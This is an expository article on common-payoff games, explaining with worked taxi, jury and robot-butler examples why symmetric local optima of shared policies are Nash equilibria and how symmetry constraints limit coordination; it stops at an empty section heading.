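# Shared policies in common-payoff games: when a local optimum is a Nash equilibrium, and when symmetry prevents coordination

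## What common-payoff games and shared policies are

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on everyone's choices. In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same payoff in every outcome. Economists also call these team games or identical-interest games, and have studied them since the 1950s as team theory, where the team may be the staff of a company. In artificial intelligence, the same model fits a group of robots or programs that share a task. It also fits the assistance game, in which a robot is assumed to have the same payoff as the human it works for, even if it still has to learn what that human wants. In a general-sum game, payoffs may differ between players, so their interests may partly conflict.

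Players who want the same outcome can still fail to coordinate. Two friends who want to meet in a city but have not agreed on a place may miss each other. Members of a team sometimes all run the same policy, as copies of one program do. A shared policy is simple to write and train, but it cannot assign different actions to different members unless something in the situation tells them apart. It is therefore useful to know what a team can achieve with a shared policy, and whether any single member could do better by deviating from it.

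### A game for two taxis

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, work with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. The taxis are the players. Each has two actions: H (drive to the people who need to go home) and W (drive to the people who need to go to work). In one version of the game both groups are so large that a trip succeeds only if both taxis make it. Emmons and colleagues set the payoff of either successful trip at 1. Suppose instead that the trip to work is worth 2, so that the two good outcomes differ:

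| | Mobile: H | Mobile: W |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto: H** | 1 | 0 |
| **Auto: W** | 0 | 2 |

Each cell holds one number because both taxis receive it. A general-sum game would need two numbers per cell.

A taxi need not settle on one action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, for example "W with probability 0.2, H with probability 0.8"; a strategy that always takes one action is deterministic. If the taxis randomise independently, with Auto choosing W with probability q and Mobile with probability p, both go to work with probability qp and both go home with probability (1 − q)(1 − p). The expected payoff is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

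2qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

With q = 0.5 and p = 0.2 this comes to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The calculation for more players works the same way, by multiplying the players' probabilities to get the chance of each combination of actions, multiplying that chance by the combination's payoff, and adding up the results.

For a fixed value of Mobile's p, the formula is a weighted average of 2p (what Auto gets from W) and 1 − p (what Auto gets from H), with weights q and 1 − q. A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two values, so if Auto can gain by changing only its own strategy, it can gain by switching to a single action. To check whether a player has a profitable change, it is therefore enough to check each action.

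A strategy profile is a list of strategies, one for each player. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines an equilibrium as a profile in which each player's strategy maximises that player's payoff while the others keep theirs fixed. The definition concerns only unilateral deviations, in which one player changes strategy and the others do not. In a joint deviation, two or more players change strategy at the same time, possibly in different ways. If both taxis drive home, the payoff is 1. If only one switches to W, the payoff falls to 0, so (H, H) is a Nash equilibrium. If both switch, the payoff rises to 2. A team can therefore be at an equilibrium even when there is a better outcome that no member can reach alone.

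### Symmetric games and symmetric profiles

The taxi game is symmetric because exchanging the two taxis' choices doesn't change the payoff. Both (H, W) and (W, H) give a payoff of 0. Not every common-payoff game is symmetric. In another version by Emmons and colleagues, the taxis still share every payoff and each group needs only one taxi, but Auto has a permit only for the work entrance and Mobile only for the home entrance. If Auto goes to work and Mobile goes home, both trips succeed and the payoff is 2. If they exchange destinations, neither taxi gets in and the payoff is 0.

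A permutation of the players is a symmetry of a game if rearranging the strategies in that way rearranges the payoffs in the same way. In a common-payoff game, this means the common payoff stays the same. If every permutation is a symmetry, the game is totally symmetric. A game can also be partly symmetric. In a fleet of two identical taxis and two identical buses, the taxis can trade places with each other, and so can the buses, but a taxi cannot trade places with a bus. An orbit is a set of players whom the symmetries can exchange for one another, and a strategy profile is symmetric if all players in the same orbit use the same strategy. In the mixed fleet, that means one strategy for the taxis and one for the buses.

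Nash's notion of symmetry was broader because it allowed swaps of actions as well as players. It covers Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Swapping the players leaves this game unchanged only if one of them also swaps heads and tails. Emmons and colleagues consider only swaps of players, but conjecture that their results extend to Nash's notion.

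For a team in which all players are interchangeable, two pieces of notation are enough. Write U(x) for the team payoff when every player plays x, and EU(a; x) for the payoff when one player plays a and all the rest play x. In the taxi game a shared policy x is just a number p, the probability of W, and

- EU(W; x) = 2p
- EU(H; x) = 1 − p
- U(x) = p · 2p + (1 − p)(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p + 1.

As in the last line, U(x) for any team is the average of EU(a; x) over the actions, weighted by the probabilities that x gives them. So a shared policy x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when EU(a; x) is at most U(x) for every action a. Every action that x uses must then give exactly U(x), because otherwise the average would be less than U(x).

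### Where shared policies come from

The most obvious source of shared policies is copied software. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, give the example of self-driving cars that run the same decision program, whose makers could not give two cars different strategies without writing a second program. Shared policies can also come from training. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and reward, each member of a team can gather its own experience and use it to update one set of network weights that they all share, which is called parameter sharing. Rules that require equal treatment are a third source. A law or treaty often has to bind all parties alike, a website treats its users alike, and an anonymous voting procedure cannot give one voter a special role. Similarly, a company may write one set of instructions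 for every employee of a given grade.

People also choose shared policies because there are fewer of them. Ten robots with three actions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic profiles, and in only three of these do all the robots use the same policy.

Players who share a strategy can still behave differently. A strategy is a plan that fixes what to do in every situation a player might meet, and two players with the same plan can meet different situations. Suppose the programmers in the permit game write the code before a fair coin decides which taxi receives which permit. A plan now has to name a destination for each of the two permits, so there are four plans. One of them is "drive where your permit is valid". If both taxis use it, they always go to different places and earn 2. Emmons and colleagues describe choosing plans before roles are assigned as acting behind a veil of ignorance, a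 phrase from the philosopher John Rawls. When each player is equally likely to end up in each role, the game of choosing plans beforehand is totally symmetric, even if the roles are very unequal.

Agents that share a policy can also act differently by chance. If two taxis both follow "W with probability 0.5" and randomize independently, they make different choices half the time. This hurts coordination in the taxi game above, but when a team needs its members to spread out, it may be the only way they can.

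### Local and global optima of a shared policy

In the taxi game, U(x) depends on a single number, p. At p = 0 both taxis always drive home and U is 1. As p grows, U falls to 0.83 at p = 0.1 and to its lowest value, 2/3, at p = 1/3. It then rises, passing 1 again at p = 2/3 and reaching 2 at p = 1, where both taxis always drive to work.

The policy "always W" is the global optimum, the best of all shared policies. The policy "always H" is a symmetric local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it if all players make the same one. Emmons and colleagues define a shared policy as locally optimal if, for some ε > 0, no shared policy that differs from it by at most ε in the probability of each action has a higher payoff. "Always H" meets this definition for any ε up to 2/3, so only a large change can improve it. A learning method that starts near p = 0 and takes small uphill steps will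 settle at "always H" and never reach the payoff of 2.

At p = 1/3 the curve is flat, so this policy is a stationary point, meaning a shared policy at which U has no first-order improvement within the allowed range. "Always H" and "always W" are also stationary points, because every permitted step from either one lowers U at first. The policy p = 1/3 is the worst shared policy, but it is still a Nash equilibrium. EU(W; x) and EU(H; x) are both 2/3, so a taxi that changes its strategy alone doesn't change the payoff. If both taxis move together to p = 0.4, the payoff rises to 0.68. In Emmons and colleagues' example with equal payoffs, the equilibrium at p = 1/2 is also the minimum. A symmetric equilibrium therefore need not be a local optimum, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from unilateral deviations, and a symmetric local optimum depends on joint deviations in which everyone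 takes the same step.

### Two older results

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, and that at least one is symmetric. His proof uses a rule for revising strategies. For each player and action, the rule calculates the player's gain from switching to that action alone, counting a loss as zero. It adds each gain to that action's probability, then divides each player's results by their total so that the new probabilities sum to 1. In the taxi game at p = 0.5, U is 0.75, while W alone would give 1 and H alone 0.5. The gains are therefore 0.25 and 0, and the new probability of W is (0.5 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6.

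Any profile that the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. Every player uses at least one action that does no better than that player's average, so its gain is zero. If any other action had a positive gain, the division would shrink the first action's probability, and the profile would change. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves some profile unchanged. For the symmetric case, Nash needed two more observations. First, interchangeable players with the same strategy have the same gains, as both taxis did in going from 0.5 to 0.6, so the rule turns symmetric profiles into symmetric profiles. Second, the average of two symmetric profiles is symmetric, so these profiles form a set without holes or gaps, and Brouwer's theorem applies to it directly.

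So a team always has some shared policy from which no member would gain by deviating alone. Nash's theorem does not establish how good that policy is. The taxi game has three symmetric equilibria, at p = 0, 1/3 and 1, with payoffs of 1, 2/3 and 2.

The other result, which Emmons and colleagues credit to the economists Marschak and Radner (1972), is that in a common-payoff game any profile with the highest possible team payoff is a Nash equilibrium. If one player could gain by deviating, the team payoff would rise too, so the profile would not have been the best. Control theorists use different terms for the same result. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) calls a strategy "person-by-person optimal" if no member can gain by deviating alone, and notes that any strategy that is optimal for the team is also person-by-person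 optimal.

Marschak and Radner's observation requires the best profile of all. Given the full payoff table, one can find it by picking the largest entry. But the table for twenty robots with three actions each has about 3.5 billion entries, and a game with many moves in sequence is worse. A team that has to share a policy may also be unable to play the best profile, as in the permit game when the two taxis must name a destination without consulting their permits. Finding the best shared policy instead means maximising a function like U over a continuous range. Emmons and colleagues note that this is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the games grow. Tewolde and colleagues proved that in team games even finding some equilibrium that respects given symmetries is, in general, as hard as the problems that gradient descent solves.

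In practice, people let a program improve a policy in small steps and accept the point where it stops, which is at best a local optimum. Marschak and Radner's one-sentence proof does not cover this case, because it requires the profile to be the best available, and a local optimum is only the best among nearby profiles. The proof also compares the profile with those a single deviator could produce. When one member of the team leaves the shared policy, the result is no longer a shared policy, so it was not among the alternatives searched. The proof therefore does not cover even the best shared policy. This leaves open whether a local optimum among shared policies guarantees anything about what one member could gain by deviating alone.

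## Two identical taxis: why a local optimum of a shared policy is a Nash equilibrium

In the main example of Emmons and colleagues, Auto and Mobile each have permits for both entrances, and each group of passengers is small enough for one taxi. When the taxis make different trips, both groups arrive and the payoff is 2. When they make the same trip, one group stays behind and the payoff is 1:

| | Mobile: H | Mobile: W |
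|---|---|---|
| **Auto: H** | 1 | 2 |
| **Auto: W** | 2 | 1 |

Two copies of a deterministic program always make the same trip, so they earn 1. A program that tosses a coin does better. If each taxi independently goes to work with probability p, they make different trips with probability 2p(1 − p), and the expected payoff is

U(p) = 1 + 2p(1 − p).

The payoff is 1.18 at p = 0.1 and 1.42 at p = 0.3. Rewriting the formula as U(p) = 1.5 − 2(p − ½)² shows that the payoff peaks at 1.5 when p = ½ and falls off evenly on both sides. The fair coin is therefore the only symmetric local optimum and the best shared policy. It still earns half a point less than having Auto drive home and Mobile drive to work, but identical taxis with identical programs cannot agree to do that.

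If only Auto leaves the shared policy and goes to work with some other probability q, while Mobile keeps tossing its fair coin, the expected payoff is 1 + q · ½ + (1 − q) · ½ = 1.5 for every q. Auto cannot change the payoff because Mobile takes the trip Auto doesn't take half the time, whatever Auto does. Both taxis tossing a fair coin is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

If Auto's probability of W is ½ + s and Mobile's is ½ + t, the payoff works out to 1.5 − 2st. When only one taxi moves, either s or t is zero and nothing changes. When both move by the same amount in the same direction, the payoff drops. (It rises if they move in opposite directions, so the coin toss is not stable against joint deviations.)

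At any other shared policy, one taxi can gain by itself. Let p be the probability of W under the shared policy x. If Mobile follows x, Auto's expected payoff is EU(W; x) = p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p for driving to work and EU(H; x) = 1 + p for driving home. With p = 0.4 these are 1.6 and 1.4, while the shared policy earns 1.48, so Auto would gain 0.12 by always driving to work. The two taxis would also gain by both raising p a little, for instance to 0.46, where U is 1.4968. Emmons and colleagues proved that in any symmetric common-payoff game, if one player can gain by leaving the shared policy, then some small change made by all players also raises the payoff.

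### The theorem

Their Theorem 4.0.2 concerns common-payoff games in which finitely many players each have finitely many actions. For any set of the game's symmetries, a strategy profile that respects them is a Nash equilibrium if no small change that also respects them raises the payoff. So for a team of interchangeable players, every symmetric local optimum is a Nash equilibrium. An action can be a complete plan for a long series of decisions, so the theorem also covers games with many moves.

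The theorem's condition involves only small changes to the policy, but its conclusion covers every change that one player could make, however large. This may seem surprising because, in general, a locally optimal profile need not be an equilibrium, since a player may gain by switching to a very different strategy.

With mixed strategies, however, a player who can gain from a large change can also gain from a small one, because the payoff is linear in one player's probabilities when the others keep theirs fixed. At p = 0.4, Auto gains 0.12 by going all the way to "always W". If it goes a tenth of the way, to 0.46, it gains a tenth as much, 0.012. So when only one player changes its strategy, any local optimum is also a global one. We still have to prove that a small step that helps when one player takes it also helps when all of them take it.

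Emmons and colleagues point out that once designers have trained a team's shared policy to a symmetric local optimum, retraining one agent while the others stay fixed cannot raise the payoff. To improve the result, the designers have to change at least two agents.

### First proof: a rare switch

Emmons and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose n interchangeable players share a policy x, and a single deviator would get EU(a; x) = U(x) + g from some action a, where g > 0. Now let every player make a private random draw before acting, playing a with a small probability ε and otherwise following x. The new policy is still shared, and it changes the probability of any action by at most ε.

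For the two taxis at p = 0.4, with a = W and ε = 0.1, there are three cases:

| Taxis whose draw comes up W | Probability | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 1.48 |
| Exactly one | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Both | 0.01 | 1 |

The average is 1.4968, which equals U(0.46). The switch raises the payoff when only one taxi makes it and lowers the payoff when both do, but exactly one taxi switches eighteen times as often as both. With ε = 0.5 the probabilities would be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the average would fall to 1.42, below the starting 1.48.

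For n players, exactly one draw comes up a with probability nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, and this case adds g to the payoff. Two or more draws come up a with probability at most ½n(n − 1)ε². Nothing is known about the payoff then, except that it can't be lower than the worst entry in the payoff table. If that entry is D below U(x), the total change is at least

nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ · g − ½n(n − 1)ε² · D.

The gain shrinks in proportion to ε, and the possible loss shrinks in proportion to ε². So however small g is and however large D is, the gain outweighs the loss once ε is small enough. For example, with ten robots, a gain of 0.01, a possible loss of 100 and ε = 0.00001, the expected gain is about 0.000001 and the expected loss is at most 0.00000045. Arbitrarily small changes of this kind therefore improve x, which contradicts the assumption that x is a local optimum.

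In this argument, the common payoff makes the deviator's gain g a gain for the whole team, and symmetry makes the gain g no matter whose draw comes up a. The permit game from the previous section shows why symmetry matters. Auto can enter only at work and Mobile only at home. If Auto goes to work with probability p and Mobile with probability q, the payoff is 1 + p − q. Emmons and colleagues note that the payoff changes at a rate of +1 in p and −1 in q. If the taxis have to use the same probability, the two effects cancel and the payoff is always 1. Every common probability is then a local optimum, but none is an equilibrium, because Auto gains by raising p unless p = 1, and Mobile gains by lowering q unless q = 0. The theorem does not apply here because exchanging the two taxis changes the game.

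### Second proof: the gradient

The second proof uses calculus and yields a little more. Treat the probabilities x(a) as separate variables, and write U(x) as a sum over all combinations of actions, each term being the payoff times the product of the n players' probabilities. By the product rule, the derivative with respect to x(a) is a sum of n terms, one per player. In each of them, that player takes a for certain and the others follow x, so the term equals EU(a; x). The players are interchangeable, so all n terms are the same:

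∂U/∂x(a) = n · EU(a; x).

For the identical taxis, U = x(W)² + x(H)² + 4x(W)x(H). Its derivative with respect to x(W) is 2x(W) + 4x(H), which is twice EU(W; x).

The probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one action's probability means lowering another's. Moving probability from b to a changes U at the rate n(EU(a; x) − EU(b; x)). Probability can be moved only from actions that x uses, so x is a stationary point exactly when every action that x uses has the highest EU of all the actions. This is also the condition for x to be a symmetric Nash equilibrium.

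The theorem follows because every local optimum is a stationary point, and therefore an equilibrium. If U had a direction of first-order improvement at x, a small enough step in that direction would raise the payoff, so x would not be a local optimum.

Ghosh and Hollender (2024) give the equivalence for two players as Lemma 2 of *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*. If the payoff table is a symmetric matrix A, the team payoff is xᵀAx, and x is a symmetric equilibrium exactly when it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising xᵀAx, the standard test for a stationary point when the variables have limits. They credit this exact version to McLennan and Tourky and add an approximate one. Roughly, if the slopes of U are within ε of satisfying the conditions, then every action that x uses earns within ε of the best action, and the reverse also holds.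 At p = 0.49 in the taxi game, for example, the slopes for W and H are 3.02 and 2.98, both within 0.02 of 3, and the two actions earn 1.51 and 1.49, a difference of 0.02. Ghosh and Hollender use the lemma to show that finding such equilibria is hard in general, even with two players.

A game with three players shows the formula at work. It comes from Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2021), in *Symmetry, Equilibria, and Robustness in Common-Payoff Games*, a workshop paper that preceded the one with the taxis. Each player chooses 0 or 1. The payoff is 0 if nobody chooses 1, −1 if one player does, 1 if two do, and −1 if all three do. If everyone chooses 1 with probability p,

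U(p) = −3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p) − p³ = −3p + 9p² − 7p³.

Its slope is −3 + 18p − 21p². For a single player facing two others who follow the policy,

- EU(1; x) = −(1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p) − p² = −1 + 4p − 4p²
- EU(0; x) = −2p(1 − p) + p² = −2p + 3p²

The difference is −1 + 6p − 7p², exactly a third of the slope. It is zero at p = (3 ± √2)/7, or about 0.227 and 0.631. Together with p = 0, where the slope is negative and p can't go any lower, this gives three symmetric equilibria:

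| p | U(p) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | local maximum (and the best shared policy) |
| 0.227 | −0.299 | minimum |
| 0.631 | −0.068 | local maximum |

"Always 1" is missing from the table because a single player who switches to 0 raises the payoff from −1 to 1.

Emmons and colleagues used this game to illustrate that even the best shared policy, "always 0", can fall short of the best outcome, in which exactly two players choose 1. If a team starts at p = 0.5 and improves its policy in small steps, p climbs to 0.631 and stops there, where the payoff is lower than if everyone chose 0. The theorem applies to this policy as well. Both actions earn a lone deviator −0.068, so no player can raise the payoff alone.

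### A minimum that is also an equilibrium

The converse of the theorem is false, as the taxi game with two large groups has already shown. When either successful trip is worth 1, the payoff in that game is

U(p) = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

Each payoff in this game is 2 minus the corresponding payoff for the identical taxis with small groups, so the payoff curve is flipped upside down. The fair coin, which was the best shared policy, is now the worst, with a payoff of 0.5. It is still a Nash equilibrium, because if Mobile tosses a fair coin, Auto succeeds half the time on either trip and can't gain by changing its policy. A player who is indifferent between its actions stays indifferent when the payoffs are flipped.

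The random draw from the first proof shows how the two games differ. Starting from p = ½, each taxi switches to W with probability 0.1. As before, neither taxi switches with probability 0.81, exactly one with probability 0.18, and both with probability 0.01. In both games, a single switch leaves the expected payoff unchanged, so only a double switch affects U. With small groups, a double switch lowers the expected payoff from 1.5 to 1, and U falls to 1.495. With large groups, it raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, and U rises to 0.505. A unilateral deviation never involves a double switch, so it leaves U unchanged in both games.

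The 2021 workshop paper describes a household version of the same game. Two children, Ali and Bo, can each do the laundry or the washing up, and the payoff goes to their parents. In one variant, the parents enjoy seeing the children work together more than they enjoy having both chores done, so the payoff is 3 if the children choose the same chore and 2 if they don't. These payoffs are those of the large-groups game plus 2, so the comparisons between actions stay the same. The fair coin is again an equilibrium, and its expected payoff of 2.5 is again the lowest of any shared policy.

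### Payoffs and policies that are slightly off

The theorem assumes that all players have exactly the same payoff and that the shared policy is exactly a local optimum. Real teams will usually meet both conditions only approximately. Emmons and colleagues mention imperfectly symmetric models, fluctuating preferences, payoffs estimated from data, and optimisation methods that stop near the optimum. For these cases they use the ε-Nash equilibrium, a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

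Suppose every payoff of every player changes by at most ε. Then a symmetric local optimum of the original game is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the altered game. This is because the expected payoff of each action changes by at most ε, so the difference between the expected payoffs of two actions changes by at most 2ε.

For example, suppose Auto's owner receives a bonus of 0.1 for each trip to work and pays a toll of 0.1 for each trip home. If Mobile tosses a fair coin, Auto's expected payoff is 1.6 for W and 1.4 for H, a difference of 0.2, the full 2ε. If Auto also tosses a fair coin, it earns 1.5 on average. It would gain 0.1 by always driving to work instead, half of what the bound allows, because it already drives to work half the time.

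Errors can also cancel. In their conference slides, Emmons and colleagues alter the game as follows, with Auto's payoff first in each cell:

| | Mobile: H | Mobile: W |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto: H** | 1 + ε, 1 − ε | 2 − ε, 2 − ε |
| **Auto: W** | 2 + ε, 2 + ε | 1 − ε, 1 + ε |

The two taxis no longer have a common payoff, but when each chooses its trip by a fair coin flip, either trip still earns a taxi 1.5 on average, so neither can gain by changing its policy alone.

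The other bound covers a policy that is only close to a local optimum. It measures closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a profile is within distance δ of a symmetric local optimum, it is an ε-Nash equilibrium with

ε = 4δ × (largest absolute payoff).

When the other players' behaviour shifts by δ, the expected payoff of any action changes by at most 2δ times the largest absolute payoff, so the difference between two actions' expected payoffs changes by at most 4δ times the largest absolute payoff. If we instead measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence ν, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the bound on the change in this difference becomes 2√(2ν) times the largest absolute payoff.

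Suppose both taxis go to work with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. At the optimum, each of the four combinations of trips has probability 0.25. With the new policy, both drive to work with probability 0.3025, both drive home with probability 0.2025, and each of the two mixed combinations has probability 0.2475. The absolute differences add up to 0.105, and δ is half of that, 0.0525. The largest payoff is 2, so the bound on what one taxi can gain by switching is 4 × 0.0525 × 2 = 0.42. The actual gain is 0.055, because the shared policy earns 1.495 and a taxi that always drives home earns 1.55.

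We can easily remove part of this slack by shifting the payoffs so that they are centred on zero. The bound depends on the size of the payoffs, but adding the same number to all of them doesn't change what anyone can gain. If every payoff were 100 higher, the bound would be about 21 and the true gain would still be 0.055. Subtracting 1.5 turns the payoffs 1 and 2 into −0.5 and 0.5, and the bound falls to 0.105.

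A more serious difficulty, which Emmons and colleagues acknowledge, is that one may not be able to tell how close a policy is to a local optimum. The gradient formula avoids this problem when the policy's slopes are known. At p = 0.55 the slope of U is 2 − 4p = −0.2. Dividing by the number of taxis gives −0.1, which is the payoff of W minus the payoff of H (1.45 − 1.55). A lone taxi therefore can't gain more than 0.1 by changing its policy, and we can calculate this bound without knowing where the optimum is.

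The two bounds rely on symmetry only through the theorem itself. Emmons and colleagues describe both as generic facts about Nash equilibria, and the bounds would hold around any equilibrium, good or bad. They limit only what one player can gain while the others keep their policies fixed, not the damage if all the taxis react to a small error at once.

### Earlier versions of the result

A related result comes from the study of voting. Condorcet jury theorems give conditions under which a group of voters with the same goal but different information decides better on average than any one of them would. The classic versions assume that people vote sincerely, each following their own information, which may not be rational even for voters who want only the right result. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that whenever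 sincere voting makes the group better than its members, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the group is better. In symmetric settings, this equilibrium can be symmetric.

A jury of three illustrates the problem. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, the majority decides, and the common payoff is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Each juror independently sees incriminating evidence with probability 0.9 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 if not. One juror alone would be right 75% of the time. If all three vote sincerely, the jury convicts 97.2% of the guilty and acquits 64.8% of the innocent, so it is right 81% of the time.

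Sincere voting is nevertheless not an equilibrium. A juror's vote matters only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 0.18 if the defendant is guilty and 0.48 if not. For a juror who has seen incriminating evidence, the cases in which the vote matters have weight 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162 with a guilty defendant and 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192 with an innocent one, so this juror should vote to acquit despite the evidence. If one juror always votes to acquit, the jury is right 82.5% of the time.

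The best rule that all three jurors can share can't be worse than sincere voting, because sincere voting is itself a shared rule. The best rule is to acquit on exculpatory evidence and to convict on incriminating evidence with probability 130/133, or about 0.977. The jury is then right 81.05% of the time, which is slightly more often than under sincere voting and still more often than a juror deciding alone. The weights for a juror with incriminating evidence are now both 0.1905, so no juror can gain by voting differently. The rule is therefore an equilibrium, as the theorem requires, whereas sincere voting was not.

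The best shared policy is a symmetric local optimum, so the theorem's claim about it goes back in effect to McLennan. Emmons and colleagues do not cite his paper and say that their result appears to be novel. Their theorem also covers every other local optimum, including poor ones such as p = 0.631 in the three-player game. This is the part that matters for a learning program, which rarely comes with a guarantee of finding the best policy. The closest results they name concern a single decision maker with imperfect recall, who can be treated as a team of copies.

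The theorem first appeared in the 2021 workshop paper, with the same proof and the same two bounds. That version also analysed how hard it is to compute a game's symmetries, which the 2022 paper leaves out. The 2022 paper instead extends the theorem to several teams whose interests may conflict. Suppose each team plays a shared policy that is locally optimal given the other teams' strategies. With those strategies fixed, each team faces a common-payoff game, so the theorem applies and no member of any team can gain by deviating alone.

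For instance, suppose a rival company picks up the home group half the time, so that a trip home is worth 0.5 on average to Auto and Mobile, while a trip to work is still worth 1. They earn 0.5 if both drive home, 1 if both drive to work and 1.5 if they split up, which gives U(p) = 0.5 + 2p − 1.5p². The best shared policy is now p = 2/3, with a payoff of about 1.17. If one taxi follows this policy, the other earns 1.5 − p/2 by playing W and 0.5 + p by playing H, and at p = 2/3 both are about 1.17. If the rival changes its policy, the payoffs change and Auto and Mobile have to find a new optimum.

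## Four butlers and two robots with private needs: teams whose members differ

Auto and Mobile in the last example were fully interchangeable, but in many teams members stand in different places, do different jobs or have different information. Emmons and colleagues state their theorem for any amount of symmetry, and the designer can decide how much of it to impose on the policies.

### Relabelling players and sorting them into orbits

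Relabelling a game's players is a symmetry if it leaves the payoffs unchanged, and applying one symmetry after another is also a symmetry. If four players sit around a square table and a quarter-turn of the seating is a symmetry, then the half-turn and the three-quarter-turn are symmetries too, because they are the quarter-turn applied two and three times. Leaving everyone in place is always a symmetry, and in some games it is the only one.

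A designer can require the policies to respect any set of a game's symmetries. The chosen symmetries sort the players into orbits, and all players in an orbit use the same strategy. Imposing the quarter-turn puts all four players at the table in one orbit, while imposing only the half-turn gives two orbits, each with two players who sit opposite each other.

The random-switch proof still works if only the members of the deviator's orbit make the draw. Suppose player 3 could raise the payoff by deviating, and a symmetry moves 3 into player 1's place. The symmetry turns 3's deviation into the same deviation by player 1. It leaves the other strategies as they were, because the profile respects the symmetry, so player 1's deviation raises the payoff by the same amount. Plan (2017) showed in *Symmetric n-player games* that even when interests conflict, if all players are in one orbit and use the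 same strategy, and one of them cannot gain by deviating, then none can.

The theorem also covers the taxis with different permits, as long as each taxi is its own orbit and so has its own policy. Their payoff is 1 + p − q, where p and q are the probabilities that Auto and Mobile drive to work. The only local optimum is p = 1 and q = 0, which earns 2 and is an equilibrium.

### Four butlers on a square

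Emmons and colleagues place a robot butler and a group of partygoers at each corner of a square, with the corners numbered 1 to 4 clockwise. Each robot holds either food or drink. A group can reach its own robot and those at the two neighbouring corners, but not the one at the opposite corner. A group contributes 0 to the common payoff if it can't reach any drink, 1 if it can reach only drink, and 2 if it can reach both food and drink.

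If only robot 1 holds drink, the groups at corners 1, 2 and 4 can reach it, and they can reach food as well. The group at corner 3 gets only food, so the total is 6. The other cases work the same way:

| Robots holding drink | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team payoff | 0 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

It makes no difference which robots hold the drink. Each group can reach all but one robot, a different one for each group, so moving a drink to another corner only changes which group does badly. The game is therefore totally symmetric. Emmons and colleagues present it as an example of rotational symmetry without total symmetry, as they do in their 2021 version, in which four radio stations choose between weather and music. This is a mistake, but it doesn't affect their calculations, because the rotations alone put all four robots in one orbit.

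Suppose all four robots share one policy and hold drink with probability p. The three robots within a group's reach all hold food with probability (1 − p)³, and then the group contributes 0. They all hold drink with probability p³, and then it contributes 1. Otherwise it contributes 2, so its expected contribution is

u(p) = 2 − 2(1 − p)³ − p³.

The slope is 6(1 − p)² − 3p², which is zero at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. At that p, u is 4(√2 − 1), or about 1.66, per group, and the team earns about 6.63. A fair coin earns 1.625 per group, and "always drink" earns 1. The best policy favours drink because a group without drink loses 2, while a group without food loses only 1.

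To check that this is an equilibrium, consider one robot and one group that can reach it. The robot's choice matters to the group only if the group's other two robots both hold food or both hold drink. Both hold food with probability (1 − p)², and bringing drink then raises the group's contribution from 0 to 2. Both hold drink with probability p², and bringing food then raises it from 1 to 2. The expected gains are 2(1 − p)² from drink and p² from food. At p = 2 − √2 both are about 0.343, so no robot can do better by changing its policy alone.

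### Letting the corners differ

If the designer imposes only the half-turn, robots 1 and 3 share one policy and robots 2 and 4 share another. The best choice is for one pair to hold food and the other to hold drink. Every group can then reach both, and the payoff is 2 per group. No profile has a higher payoff, so the theorem isn't needed to show that this one is an equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues add that the theorem would have established this even if nobody had worked out the best policy.

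The old shared policy is still an equilibrium of the game, but it is no longer a local optimum. Let robots 1 and 3 raise their probability of holding drink by t, while robots 2 and 4 lower theirs by t. The payoff per group becomes

1.657 + 1.414t²,

which is 1.671 at t = 0.1. A single robot can't produce this gain, and neither can a change that all four make together. A learning program that trained one set of weights for all four would stop at 1.657. If the designer then gave each pair its own copy of the weights, a small difference between the copies would be enough for training to continue.

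Because the game is totally symmetric, the designer can also give robot 4 its own policy and have the other three share one. The team payoff is linear in robot 4's probabilities, so in some best policy it always holds the same thing, which turns out to be food. If the other three each hold drink with probability a, the payoff is 18a − 12a² + a³, which peaks at about 7.25 when a = 4 − √10 ≈ 0.838. This is also an equilibrium. If any one of the three changes what it holds, the team still gets 7.25, and if robot 4 switches to drink, the payoff falls to 5.30.

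| Robots that share a policy | Orbits | Deterministic profiles | Best payoff per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 2 | 1.66 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.81 |
| 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| None | 4 | 16 | 2 |

Splitting an orbit can't lower the best payoff, because every profile that was available before is still available. It can raise the best payoff by giving the designer more policies to choose from, but it doesn't always do so. Here, four separate policies earn no more than two, and two arrangements with the same number of orbits earn different amounts.

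Finer orbits require a way to tell the robots apart. If all four run the same program, it needs an input that identifies the robot's corner. Otherwise the designer has to install different programs. But more policies don't always make the search harder. Without symmetry constraints, the designer of the butlers can pick the largest of the sixteen entries in the payoff table instead of maximising a polynomial.

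### When the arrangement matters

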